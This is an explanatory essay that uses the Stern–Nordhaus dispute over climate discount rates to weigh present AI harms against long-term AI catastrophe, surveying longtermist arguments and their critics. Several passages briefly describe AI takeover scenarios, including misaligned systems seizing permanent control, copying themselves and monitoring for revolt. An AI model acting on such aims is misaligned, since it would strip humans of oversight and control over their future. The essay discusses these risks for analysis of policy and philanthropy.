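# What the climate discounting dispute teaches about weighing present AI harms against long-term AI risk

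## How discounting works and what Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about

A government or charitable foundation that wants to reduce the damage from artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide how to split a fixed budget between addressing harms that AI systems cause now and keeping much more capable future systems under human control. The benefits arrive at different times and go to different people, and some are far less certain than others.

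Climate economists have spent decades on a similar problem. People alive today pay to cut greenhouse gas emissions, while most of the benefit goes to people who will live a century or more from now. Economists compare the two by discounting, which means reducing the value of a future cost or benefit by some percentage, called the discount rate, for each year of delay. The best-known dispute over how high the rate should be followed the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, which the British government published in 2006.

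### Present AI harms and long-term alignment failure

Present AI harms are the damage AI systems already do. A chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, or a screening program turns down qualified job applicants because of their sex or race. Criminals use a cloned voice to defraud a pensioner. A company replaces its translators with software. Cases like these have actual victims, and with enough effort somebody could find and count them.

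In AI research, "alignment" means making an AI system's aims match what people intend. In a long-term alignment failure, advanced AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, and humans permanently lose control or go extinct. This is one kind of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It has no victims yet, and people who study it disagree widely about how likely it is.

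"Long-term" can describe either when an event happens or how long its effects last. A leak from a nuclear waste store in the year 3000 would be long-term in the first sense, and an asteroid that wiped out humanity next year would be long-term in the second. Alignment failure counts as long-term because of its effects, since extinction in 2035 would still be a loss to the people who would otherwise have lived in 2135. When it would happen, if it happens at all, is a separate question.

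The difference matters because discounting depends on when a loss occurs. A high discount rate shrinks the entire loss from a failure a century away. If the failure is ten years away, much of the loss falls on people already alive, and the same rate shrinks that part relatively little. Climate change is a simpler case because most of its damage both comes late and lasts a long time.

### Present value

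Suppose a safe account pays 5% interest a year. Someone who deposits $100 today will have $105 in a year's time, so for that person a promise of $105 next year is worth about as much as $100 in hand. Economists say that the present value of the $105 is $100. Over longer periods the interest compounds, and the general rule is

present value = X / (1 + r)^t

where X is the future sum, r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the sum arrives. Economists normally leave inflation out by measuring everything in today's prices.

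Because t is an exponent, small differences in r produce very large differences in present value over a century. At 1.4% a year, the present value of a future sum halves with every 50 years of delay. At 5.5%, it halves with every 13 years.

If $1 million of damage will happen in 100 years, its present value is about $249,000 at a discount rate of 1.4% and about $4,700 at 5.5%, a ratio of about 53. A government that uses the lower rate should be willing to pay $200,000 today to prevent the damage, while one that uses the higher rate should refuse to pay even $5,000. The two governments may still agree completely about what will happen, to whom, and how certain it is.

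The argument for the smaller figure is that money invested now can grow to cover the damage later. Anyone who can earn 5.5% a year for a century could invest $4,700 now and have $1 million when the damage comes, enough to pay for it in full. This assumes that the investment lasts that long, that its proceeds reach the victims, and that money can make up for the damage. Economists and philosophers also dispute whether market returns should set the discount rate at all.

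### Building the Ramsey formula

Most climate economists build their discount rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and economist of the 1920s. The philosopher J. Paul Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, derives it from a social welfare function, which is a rule that gives every possible future a score so that one can rank them from best to worst. The most common version in climate economics adds up human wellbeing across all years:

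W = sum over all years t of N_t × w(c_t) / (1 + δ)^t

Here c_t is average consumption per person in year t, measured as the dollar value of the goods and services people enjoy. The function w converts consumption into wellbeing, and N_t is the number of people alive that year. The formula assumes that everyone alive in a given year consumes the average amount. Kelleher points out that this is plainly false, but it keeps the mathematics manageable.

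The divisor contains δ (delta), the rate of pure time preference, which counts future wellbeing for less only because it comes later. A year of good health in 2126 adds as much to the score as one in 2026 if δ is zero, and less if δ is positive. Kelleher describes δ as a hurdle, since a policy that takes one unit of wellbeing from people this year has to produce at least 1 + δ units next year, or the score falls. A policy that moves wellbeing between two people alive at the same time faces no such hurdle. In his view, a positive δ therefore discriminates against future wellbeing, and a higher δ discriminates more.

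The other part of the discount rate comes from w. An extra $1,000 changes the life of a farm labourer who earns $2,000 a year, and a surgeon would barely notice it. Economists usually capture this with the function

w = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

in which η (eta) sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. (When η is exactly 1 the function turns into a logarithm.) The wellbeing that one more dollar brings is then proportional to c^(−η). With η = 0 the dollar does as much good for the surgeon as for the labourer. With η = 1, a person who is twice as rich gets half as much wellbeing from it, and with η = 2 only a quarter.

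Now suppose that society gives up one dollar of consumption this year in order to have more next year. How much must come back for the score to stay level? If consumption per person grows at the rate g, people next year will be richer by a factor of 1 + g, so each extra dollar will do only (1 + g)^(−η) times as much good as it would today. Pure time preference then takes off a further 1 + δ. To break even, the dollar has to return as (1 + δ) × (1 + g)^η dollars. For small rates this is very close to 1 + δ + ηg, which gives the Ramsey formula for the discount rate on consumption:

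r = δ + ηg

With δ = 1.5%, η = 2 and g = 2%, the formula gives 5.5% and the exact calculation 5.6%.

The three letters stand for different kinds of things. For anyone who uses the formula as an ethical guide, δ is a judgement about whether dates matter in themselves. g is a forecast of consumption growth, and could be wrong. η is harder to classify. The economist Martin Weitzman (2007) explained in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* that it measures both aversion to inequality between people and aversion to risk. Someone who thinks it far more urgent to give $100 to a poor family than to a rich one has a high η. In a growing economy, that view is a reason to spend less on the future, because the present generation is poorer than its great-grandchildren will be. If consumption were expected to shrink, g would be negative and the same high η would be a reason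 to spend more on the future.

So a dollar and a unit of wellbeing need different discount rates. Economists discount a future dollar at δ + ηg, because it comes later and its recipient will probably be richer. They discount a future unit of wellbeing at δ alone. A richer patient in 2126 will not suffer less from a day of severe pain, and the conversion from dollars to wellbeing has already accounted for wealth. Someone who rejects pure time preference, and so sets δ at zero, can still discount future dollars heavily, because growth discounting, the ηg part, can be large.

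### The Stern Review

In July 2005 Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, asked the economist Nicholas Stern to review the economics of climate change. Stern and a team at the Treasury published a 700-page report on 30 October 2006. They concluded that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world economic output (GDP) every year, now and forever. Counting a wider range of effects could raise the figure to 20% or more. They put the cost of avoiding the worst effects at about 1% of GDP a year.

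Stern's team arrived at a loss of 5% of GDP "now and forever" by projecting damage that starts small and grows over centuries, then calculating what constant percentage cut in consumption, beginning at once, would be equally bad. The figure is therefore not an estimate of what warming was costing in 2006. In their central climate scenario, with market damage and the risk of catastrophe included, the average result was 5.0%. Adding harm to health and the environment raised it to 10.9%, and also assuming a more sensitive climate raised it to 14.4%. Each figure combines losses from very different periods into one number, and the discount rate determines how much weight each period gets. William Cline, an economist who supported Stern's general conclusions, was uncomfortable that more than 90% of the damage in money terms fell after 2200.

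The Stern Review advised making deep emissions cuts early. According to its summary, as excerpted in Grist's *climate change economics*, the world should hold greenhouse gases between 450 and 550 parts per million, with each gas counted as the amount of carbon dioxide that has the same warming effect. The level at the time was 430 and rising by more than two a year. Staying within the range meant cutting emissions to at least 25% below their level at the time by 2050. Stern's team also estimated that if the world did nothing to limit emissions, one more tonne of carbon would cause about $312 of damage, or about $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which was higher than most earlier estimates.

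Most economists who had modelled the problem recommended a gentler policy. Weitzman described the majority view as a "climate policy ramp", with modest cuts at first and much stricter ones later. On that path, concentrations would pass 600 parts per million within a century, and temperatures would keep rising after that. He thought Stern's advice differed from the rest mainly because Stern used a very low discount rate.

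Stern had set δ at 0.1% a year and η at 1, with consumption per person growing at 1.3%. The Ramsey formula turns these into 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. (The Review in fact ran many scenarios, each with its own growth and so its own discount rate, and 1.4% is roughly the average.)

Stern thought that a later birth date was no reason to count a person's wellbeing for less. He set δ at 0.1% rather than zero only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. His δ was therefore a hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet. At 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction over a century is nearly 10%, which is not small. Climate economists could treat the rate as a background assumption, but spending meant to prevent extinction may change it.

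### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus of Yale, a pioneer of climate economics, was the most prominent critic. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he argued that Stern's case for drastic immediate action depended decisively on two choices, a pure time preference close to zero and a particular value of η. He wrote that the case would not survive assumptions closer to the interest and savings rates observed in real markets.

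Nordhaus used a δ of about 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of about 2% a year, which give a discount rate of 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%. He put these values into DICE, his computer model of the world economy and climate. The best policy in the model was a carbon price of about $35 per tonne of carbon in 2015, with emissions that year 14% below what they would otherwise have been. The cut grew to 43% by 2100. When Nordhaus ran the same model with Stern's δ and η, the 2015 price rose to about $360 and that year's emissions cut rose to 53%. Both runs used the same climate science and damage estimates, so the tenfold difference in price came entirely from the change in discounting.

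A simpler calculation by Weitzman gets to the same place without a computer model. Suppose the world gives up 1% of GDP now and so avoids damage worth 5% of GDP a hundred years later. The economy will have grown in the meantime, so 5% of GDP will be many more dollars by then. Growth therefore raises the benefit at the rate g while discounting lowers it at the rate r, and the benefit for each dollar of cost is

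5 × e^(100 × (g − r))

where e is the constant that describes continuous compounding. Stern's values give $4.50 of benefit for every dollar spent. Weitzman's guess at what most economists would accept was a "trio of twos", meaning 2% for δ, 2 for η and 2% for g, which makes a discount rate of 6%. On those figures a dollar of cost buys about ten cents of benefit. Nordhaus's values give about 15 cents.

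Stern's result in this sum hardly depends on growth. When η is 1, the discounting due to growth exactly cancels what growth adds to the damage, leaving only δ, at 0.1 percent. Weitzman thought Stern's choices amounted to "stacking the deck", because they combined the lowest conceivable δ with about the lowest η that any economist would defend. He conceded that a handful of distinguished economists shared Stern's view of δ. In 2008 Stern told a House of Commons committee that he was in good company on this point, and named Ramsey, Keynes, Robert Solow and Amartya Sen.

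Even some economists who accepted the low δ criticized the low η. Partha Dasgupta of Cambridge accepted 0.1% for pure time preference, but he calculated that combining it with an η of 1 implied that society should save 97.5% of its income, which he called absurd. His calculation left out technological progress and population growth. An economist named Smith later did the calculation using the same description of the economy as Stern and Nordhaus and got between 25% and 32%, which is high but hardly absurd. Stern eventually conceded that there was a case for a higher η. He added that anyone who adopted one should also favour much more redistribution from rich to poor within the present generation, a consequence his critics rarely emphasized.

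### Where the factor of 53 comes from

Impatience explains only part of the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, although people often describe the dispute as one between caring equally for all generations, as Stern does, and preferring one's own, as Nordhaus does. The table shows how the value of preventing the $1 million of damage in 100 years changes as Stern's assumptions are replaced with Nordhaus's, one part at a time.

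| Assumptions | Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's δ, η and g | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus's δ, with Stern's η and g | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Stern's δ, with Nordhaus's η and g | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus's δ, η and g | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Switching from Stern's pure time preference to Nordhaus's divides the present value by about four, while switching to Nordhaus's growth discounting divides it by about fourteen. Most of the gap between the two men therefore lies in how much richer they thought future people would be, and in how much that should matter. Some of it is a difference between growth forecasts, 1.3% against 2%, which no ethical argument could settle. Weitzman made a similar point when he noted that a δ of zero, an η of 3 and growth of 2% also produce a discount rate of 6%, so an economist who refuses on principle to give people less weight because they live later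 can still end up close to Nordhaus.

The gap also narrows when the harm is a loss of wellbeing rather than dollars, because only δ then applies. A unit of wellbeing a century from now keeps about 90% of its weight at Stern's 0.1% and about 23% at Nordhaus's 1.5%, which is a fourfold difference instead of a 53-fold one. Anyone applying a discount rate from climate economics to AI therefore has to decide first whether the loss is one of money or of wellbeing. A lost salary can be counted as money, but extinction is harder to treat that way because it leaves no richer descendants to bear the loss.

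### Three arguments that carry over to AI

The climate dispute includes arguments about time preference, growth and catastrophe, and all three bear on how to divide an AI budget.

The argument about time preference is over δ. If later wellbeing counts as much as present wellbeing, even an improbable threat to every future generation puts an enormous amount at stake. If the weight of later wellbeing falls by 1.5% a year, people born in 500 years count for less than a thousandth as much as people today, and most of the case for protecting them must rest on other grounds.

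Growth discounting is unusual in the case of AI because the technology that might cause a disaster might also make people much richer. A high growth rate (g) is a reason to spend on the people AI harms today before those it harms later, who would be richer. This reasoning holds only if the growth happens and the losses can be measured in money.

Weitzman disagreed with both sides about how to treat catastrophe. He thought Stern's discount rate was too low, but he also thought that standard models, including those that claimed to deal with uncertainty, failed to account properly for very large losses with small probabilities. He was particularly concerned about a fat tail, a feature of a probability distribution in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. He proposed that governments treat spending on climate less as a way of moving consumption from one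 generation to another and more as insurance against ruin that ordinary savings could not repair. This argument led him to some of Stern's conclusions without accepting Stern's discount rate.

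## The case for putting long-term AI catastrophe first

People who would spend most of an AI budget on preventing catastrophe usually start by arguing that δ, the rate of pure time preference, should be zero. If they are right, a death in 2400 counts as much as a death this year, and the number of people who will live in the future matters a great deal.

### Why the date of a harm should carry no weight

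The view is older than climate economics. In 1928, Frank Ramsey thought that valuing later enjoyments less was indefensible and came from a weak imagination, though he allowed for a positive δ in part of his work. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit set out the case at length in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* in 1983 and returned to it a year later in *Reasons and Persons*.

Parfit held that "a mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral". He thought people discount for time because delay tends to accompany other things that do matter. A later harm may be less likely to happen, or its victims may be richer. But these things don't always accompany delay, so he wanted planners to count them directly. Distance in space also tends to accompany things that matter, since most people live near their families and fellow citizens, yet nobody proposes discounting harms to strangers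 by a fixed percentage for each yard of distance.

A discount rate can also hide a mistaken assumption. Suppose a policy will cause some children to be born with a genetic deformity, and the government plans to pay each of them a fixed sum. Compensating a child born in twenty years costs less today, because the money can earn interest in the meantime. But if the government won't pay, perhaps because nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused, this is no longer a reason to give the later child less weight. A planner who has already built it into the discount rate will still treat that child as less important.

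Discounting deaths at any constant positive rate makes one death now outweigh any given number of deaths far enough in the future. At 1% a year, which is lower than Nordhaus's 1.5%, one death today counts as much as 1.01^t deaths t years from now.

| Years from now | Deaths then that count for as much as one today |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 500 | 145 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 |
| 2,000 | 440 million |
| 2,300 | 8.7 billion |

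The last figure is larger than the present population of the world. An official in the 270s BC who applied the same 1% would have let everyone now alive die to save one contemporary. A lower rate only delays this result, which takes about 23,000 years at 0.1%. Parfit used 5% in his example and wrote that one death next year would then count for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The correct figure is nearer 300 million, which hardly weakens his point.

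This refutes only a discount rate that stays above zero forever. Someone could give people alive today double weight, or favour only their own children and grandchildren, and the numbers would not grow without limit. Parfit was open to some extra concern for one's own descendants, as long as it levelled off after a few generations and did not excuse grave harm. But giving the living double weight makes little difference if future people outnumber them by thousands to one.

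Another defence keeps a positive δ but, as Stern did, bases it on the chance of catastrophe. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, extends Stern's reasoning from extinction to any outside event that would make the choice of policy irrelevant. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen had objected in 1992 to discounting for time rather than for probability. Mintz-Woo answers that a planner can account for probability by discounting for time, and that this is simpler than valuing every possible disaster. His method requires the event to be equally likely under every policy, so it does not suit spending meant to prevent extinction.

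*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) reports that almost all moral philosophers accept a rate of pure time preference (δ) of zero. Its list of supporters includes John Broome, whose *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992) was an early report on climate economics. Economists are more divided. In a 2018 survey of specialists in discounting, 38% sided with Ramsey and Stern.

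### The argument for strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's defence of strong longtermism now appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad that includes both supporters and critics.

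Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as everything from about a century ahead. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is nearly the best overall is also nearly the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years. They have in mind a society or a philanthropist deciding which causes to fund, and a graduate choosing a career. They do not claim that the argument holds for every choice.

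The argument for putting long-term AI catastrophe first needs three premises, one of which is that future people matter as much as present people. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley express this premise as the claim that all the consequences of an action matter, whenever they happen.

Another premise is that there may be a great many future people. Estimates of how long mammal species last on average range from half a million to six million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. If humanity survives for another million years, with ten billion lives in each century, 10^14 people (a hundred trillion) are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill consider this figure very cautious because it excludes space settlement and conscious computer programs. Their main estimate, which allows for both, is 10^24.

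These figures are probability-weighted averages over possible futures, so the futures with the most lives dominate them. A 50% chance that humanity dies out very soon would only halve the average, while a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years would multiply the cautious figure by about a hundred. Readers who find space settlement absurd can exclude it and still get 10^14. Falling birth rates are a better reason for doubt, since the population might shrink after 2100 instead of levelling off.

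Numbers like these matter only if people can affect how the future goes, so the remaining premise is that some present actions have lasting effects on it. Most effects of most actions fade, or at least become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in "persistent states", conditions that the world is likely to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. If people can change the odds of the world ending up in one persistent state rather than another, the effects of their actions will not fade.

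The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who helped found the study of existential risk, also argue from permanence. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Ord would not count a war as existential even if civilization took several thousand years to recover from it. Bostrom argued in 2013 that because so much could be lost, even a tiny reduction in the risk has enormous value. On the cautious figure of 10^14 future lives, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives.

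In *Summary thread*, a 2025 online collection of notes by contributors to the Oxford volume, Ord compares speeding up progress with preventing an existential catastrophe. If life is generally improving, reaching every future milestone a year earlier makes each later year a little better. But he finds that the total gain does not grow with the length of humanity's future, while the gain from preventing an existential catastrophe does.

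Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question whether preventing extinction deserves special priority. If a plague kills 10% of the people alive and every later generation is 10% smaller as a result, the number of future lives lost for each present death is the same as in extinction. Preventing extinction then does no more good per present life saved than preventing the plague. It does more good only if the population would at least partly recover from the plague, and the economic models of fertility that they examine do not guarantee this. A longtermist could accept this argument and spend more on preventing large disasters that fall short of extinction.

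To get from these claims to an obligation, Greaves and MacAskill add that when the stakes are very high, and the best option breaks no serious moral rule and requires only a modest sacrifice, people ought to choose that option or one nearly as good. A donor deciding where to send money already set aside for charity is in that position.

### What $100 might buy

Greaves and MacAskill compare AI safety with one of the cheapest proven ways to save lives now, giving out insecticide-treated bednets where malaria is common. At about $4,000 per life saved, $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI they assume that

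- the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century is 0.1%;
- $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes.

So $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.1% × 1%, which is one in 100,000. There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, and each lowers the risk by one in a trillion. If 10^14 future lives are at stake, $100 saves

10^−12 × 10^14 = 100 lives

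or 4,000 times as many as the bednets. With 10^24 lives at stake it saves a trillion.

The longtermist argument uses bednets, which save a life for $4,000, as a rough ceiling on the good that money can do in the near future. If that is correct, the argument also settles how to divide an AI budget, because few projects against biased hiring software or voice-cloning fraud could plausibly do as much good per dollar.

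The assumed 0.1% is low by the standards of people who study the subject. Ord's 2020 estimate was 10%, based on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century and a 20% chance that it would then lead to existential catastrophe. The 1% has much less support, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence on what spending on AI safety achieves. They rely on the size of the margin, since AI safety would still match bednets if $1 billion lowered the risk by only one in 400 million. They also acknowledge that their conclusion would be wrong if there were 10^14 future lives, a risk of 0.001% and spending that removed 0.001% of it, because $100 would then save only 0.001 lives. They consider those numbers unreasonable, but accept that the matter is contentious.

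The result also depends on setting δ, the rate of pure time preference, to zero. If the 10^14 lives are spread evenly over a million years, at 100 million a year, a rate of 1% reduces them to only ten billion lives in present terms (100 million divided by 0.01). Spending $100 on AI safety then saves 0.01 lives, fewer than the bednets do. Some philosophers reject the method when the probabilities are so small. Thorstad objects that if such risks recur every century, surviving this century secures far less of the future than the calculation assumes.

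### Why AI rather than climate change

Longtermists think AI fits their argument better than climate change does, mainly because the loss would be permanent. Most climate damage makes life worse for people who still exist and can move, rebuild and change their governments. Nobody could do this after extinction, and people who had lost control to an AI system might not be able to either. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a ruling AI would not age, could copy itself as easily as people copy software, and could watch for any sign of revolt. They think its power could last as long as civilization.

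Another reason is that future people cannot vote, go to court or pay today's AI companies to slow down. People whom warming will harm in 2150 cannot influence today's decisions in these ways either, but they will exist, and earlier generations could in principle leave them money in compensation. If AI caused human extinction, there would be nobody to compensate, so one of the reasons Parfit allowed for worrying less about later harms would not apply.

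Longtermists also argue that work on AI risk is short of money. Around 2020, Open Philanthropy was the only large foundation with AI risk as a main focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on it. Early money in a neglected field tends to do the most good, because funders can take the best opportunities first. Spending has grown since then, which weakens the case for each additional dollar. Greaves and MacAskill are not sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the most valuable work of this kind.

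### People who might never be born

Many people believe they have duties to whoever will exist, but no duty to bring anyone into existence. Philosophers call a view person-affecting if it counts an outcome as worse only when it is worse for somebody. On such a view, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but the people who would have lived later lose nothing, because they never exist. Shulman and Thornley, who want governments to do far more about catastrophes, list this objection among the limits of the longtermist argument, along with the extreme costs it would ask voters to accept.

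If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, $100 spent on AI safety saves about 0.008 lives on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, a third as many as the same money spent on bednets. If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, it saves 0.8, far more than bednets. So if we leave out future generations, whether AI safety saves more lives than bednets depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

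Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI differs from an asteroid here. An AI system that seized power might create vast numbers of other minds, and if those minds could suffer or flourish, there would be a large population whether or not the AI took over. They also describe a dictator who uses obedient AI to make his rule permanent. Both cases affect how well a large population will live, which matters on most theories of population ethics.

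The reply works for those cases, but people fear other outcomes from AI too. The dictator's AI does exactly what he intends, so his rule is not an alignment failure. And if an AI system killed everyone and left only unconscious machinery running, the objection would still stand, because nobody would exist to be worse off.

Their other reply comes from climate policy. Any large climate policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes who is born. A woman flooded out of her home in 2200 could not complain that a stricter policy would have given her a better life, because under that policy she would never have been born. Anyone who counts only harms to particular people must conclude that governments did not owe her the stricter policy, which Greaves and MacAskill think is plainly false. They are right, but it does not follow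 that an empty planet is a loss, because someone can hold that whoever lives in 2200 should live well and still see nothing wrong with nobody being alive then.

That middle position has its own problems. If adding a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, a policy that badly harms people today but adds many good lives later may also count as neither better nor worse overall, because the neutral additions offset the harm. Broome named this "greedy neutrality". Steele (2022), a philosopher at the Australian National University, concludes that critics of longtermism cannot easily rely on neutrality, since predictions about future people still affect what we may do to present ones. She advises them to attack longtermism's empirical assumptions instead.

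### Effects nobody can foresee

Of these assumptions, the most open to challenge is that anyone can tell what will help people centuries from now. Greaves and MacAskill give an example that counts against their own position. A medieval ruler who wanted to benefit the distant future might have spread Christianity by force, and would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution. People today may be just as unable to see what matters most.

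They answer that a choice can still be reasonable if it rests on the best estimates available at the time, and that those estimates can allow for possibilities nobody has thought of. A related worry is that even trivial acts have large effects that nobody can predict. A shopping trip may change who is born in 300 years, but it is as likely to lead to a good person as to a bad one, so the unknown effects cancel out. Funding AI safety differs because it has an intended effect, and they think it too pessimistic to say that such work is as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer. A funder also has to judge only whether the work will lower the chance of a disaster in the coming decades, and doesn't need to predict what life will be like in the year 3000, only that nobody will be alive then if humanity has gone extinct.

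Asteroid detection shows that this can work. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on a survey that found more than 90% of the asteroids at least a kilometre wide that pass near the Earth. Astronomers understand the physics of every step from spotting an asteroid to preventing its impact. AI safety researchers have no comparable understanding. They disagree about which lines of work will matter, and a technique that makes AI systems more reliable may also help a company to sell more powerful ones sooner. The medieval ruler, too, believed that he was more likely to do good than harm. Greaves and MacAskill count this kind of cluelessness and their cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in their case. They suggest that a society too unsure to act directly could fund research or invest the money until it knew more, though waiting is of little use against a danger that may arrive first.

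Their answer also defends only a narrow range of spending. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard argument concerns a small set of risks and choices. It puts work that plausibly lowers the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control ahead of relief for people whom AI harms today. It does not give a project that priority merely because its backers expect it to improve the twenty-second century.

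## The case for putting present AI harms first

Someone who sets δ at zero, and so gives no weight to when a harm occurs, can still think that the people AI harms today should come first. The American economist Thomas Schelling made a similar case about climate change in a 1995 paper on discounting. He asked why people who would make sacrifices for richer future generations did so little for the poor who were already alive.

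### Schelling's question

If rich countries pay to cut emissions, most of the benefit goes to countries that are now poor, because climate damage is worst there. Most of that benefit arrives at least fifty years later, when Schelling expected the recipients to be much richer than their grandparents. He found it strange that anyone would give up one or two per cent of national income for half a century to help future Indians, Chinese and Indonesians, but not a tenth of that to help living ones. Economists' models had the same gap, since they transferred income to later generations but never between people living at the same time. Today's Chinese got nothing, he wrote, while "future Chinese we treat as part of the family". Tol (2026), in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling*, collects these passages and calls the puzzle the Schelling Paradox.

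The case for putting present harms first does not depend on impatience. Schelling (2000), in *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, held that pure time preference concerns when people enjoy their own consumption, not what they give to strangers. He saw emissions cuts as foreign aid that should compete with other foreign aid. He thought that if rich countries were willing to spend heavily on Bangladesh's climate a century ahead, anyone responsible for Bangladesh would ask for the money now. It could help with the floods of the next twenty or thirty years, and a richer Bangladesh would cope better with later ones.

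Tol considers four possible answers to Schelling and rejects them all. Climate change is in the news every day and poverty isn't, but that only explains why people care more about climate change. Unborn people can't defend themselves, but their prosperity depends on their parents', so neglecting the parents also harms the children. Causing harm may be worse than failing to relieve it, but rich countries also cause harm when they keep out migrants who would send money home. Climate change may be irreversible, but poverty traps are too.

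Two of these answers work better for AI. If a company's chatbot harms a user by giving her dangerous advice, she has a claim on that company that a stranger with malaria does not, because the company caused the harm. This favours putting present victims first. Irreversibility favours putting long-term risk first, since nothing could undo extinction, whereas outside help has got people out of deep poverty.

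Whether aid protects future people better than emissions cuts is a factual question. In Tol's earlier modelling, a dollar of aid reduced climate damage by more than a dollar of emissions cuts in some countries but not in others. Actual programmes have also had mixed results. Early warnings and storm shelters cut the death toll of a major flood or cyclone in Bangladesh from hundreds of thousands to hundreds. The Great Green Wall, which was meant to halt the desert's spread in Africa, lost its funding or wasted it.

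### What a dollar is worth to a poor person

Climate economists' own η, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer, supports Schelling's argument. A dollar for a person with a tenth of the average income counts 10^η times as much as a dollar for a person with the average income. The table sets the value of a dollar to the average person today at 1.

| Who gets the extra dollar | η = 1 | η = 2 |
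|---|---|---|
| Someone today with a tenth of average income | 10 | 100 |
| Someone today with average income | 1 | 1 |
| Someone with average income in 100 years, after 2% growth a year | 0.14 | 0.019 |

With an η of 2 and growth of 2%, the values Nordhaus used, a dollar does over 5,000 times as much good for the poor person today as for the average person a century from now. An economist who gives less weight to gains for our descendants because they will be richer must, by the same rule, give more weight to gains for poor people alive today. Stern made a similar point about critics who wanted a higher η.

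The economist Brad DeLong quantified the inconsistency in a 2006 column for Project Syndicate. Stern's critics thought that $70 mattered more to people today than $500 would to the richer people of 2100. Average income was then about $40,000 in the United States, Japan and Western Europe, and less than $6,000 in the poorer half of the world. DeLong argued that, by the critics' logic, governments should tax the rich another $500 even if only $70 of it reached the poor. With an η of 2 and those incomes, giving $70 to a poor person does as much good as giving about $3,100 to a rich one.

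Income weighting counts harm to some victims of AI much more than harm to others. It strongly favours a Kenyan who labels violent images for a few dollars an hour to train a chatbot to avoid them. It does little for a Californian graduate who can't find work as a programmer, since she is probably still richer than most people in the world. Following Schelling's argument strictly would mean giving much of an AI budget to malaria charities. The weights also apply only to money, not to deaths. People who would put present AI harms first therefore need reasons that are specific to AI.

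### The critics from AI ethics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and the paper's authors objected.

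Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter ignored what AI companies were already doing. They said companies were exploiting workers, taking other people's data to build products and filling the internet with synthetic text and images, while a few companies gained a great deal of power. They wanted laws that would make companies label synthetic media and disclose their training data, and would hold them accountable for what their products do. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

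Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers longtermism and six related movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the movements' vision of utopia drives the race to build AI that can do everything. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose, because nobody can list the conditions in which it has to work. They conclude that developers should build narrower tools.

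Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report the reply that the acronym lumps together quite different ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The reply is sound in that an idea's origins do not show whether it is true. But it does not address the engineering argument, which someone who fears extinction could also accept.

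In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "AI" as a marketing term for many kinds of automation. They argue that people who predict paradise and people who predict extinction both wrongly believe that companies are close to building superhuman minds. Meanwhile, they say, employers use the technology to hold down wages, and governments use it to replace public services with worse ones.

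The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more moderate case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods. That would leave time to find and correct mistakes. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of shock than restrict AI to a few trusted companies.

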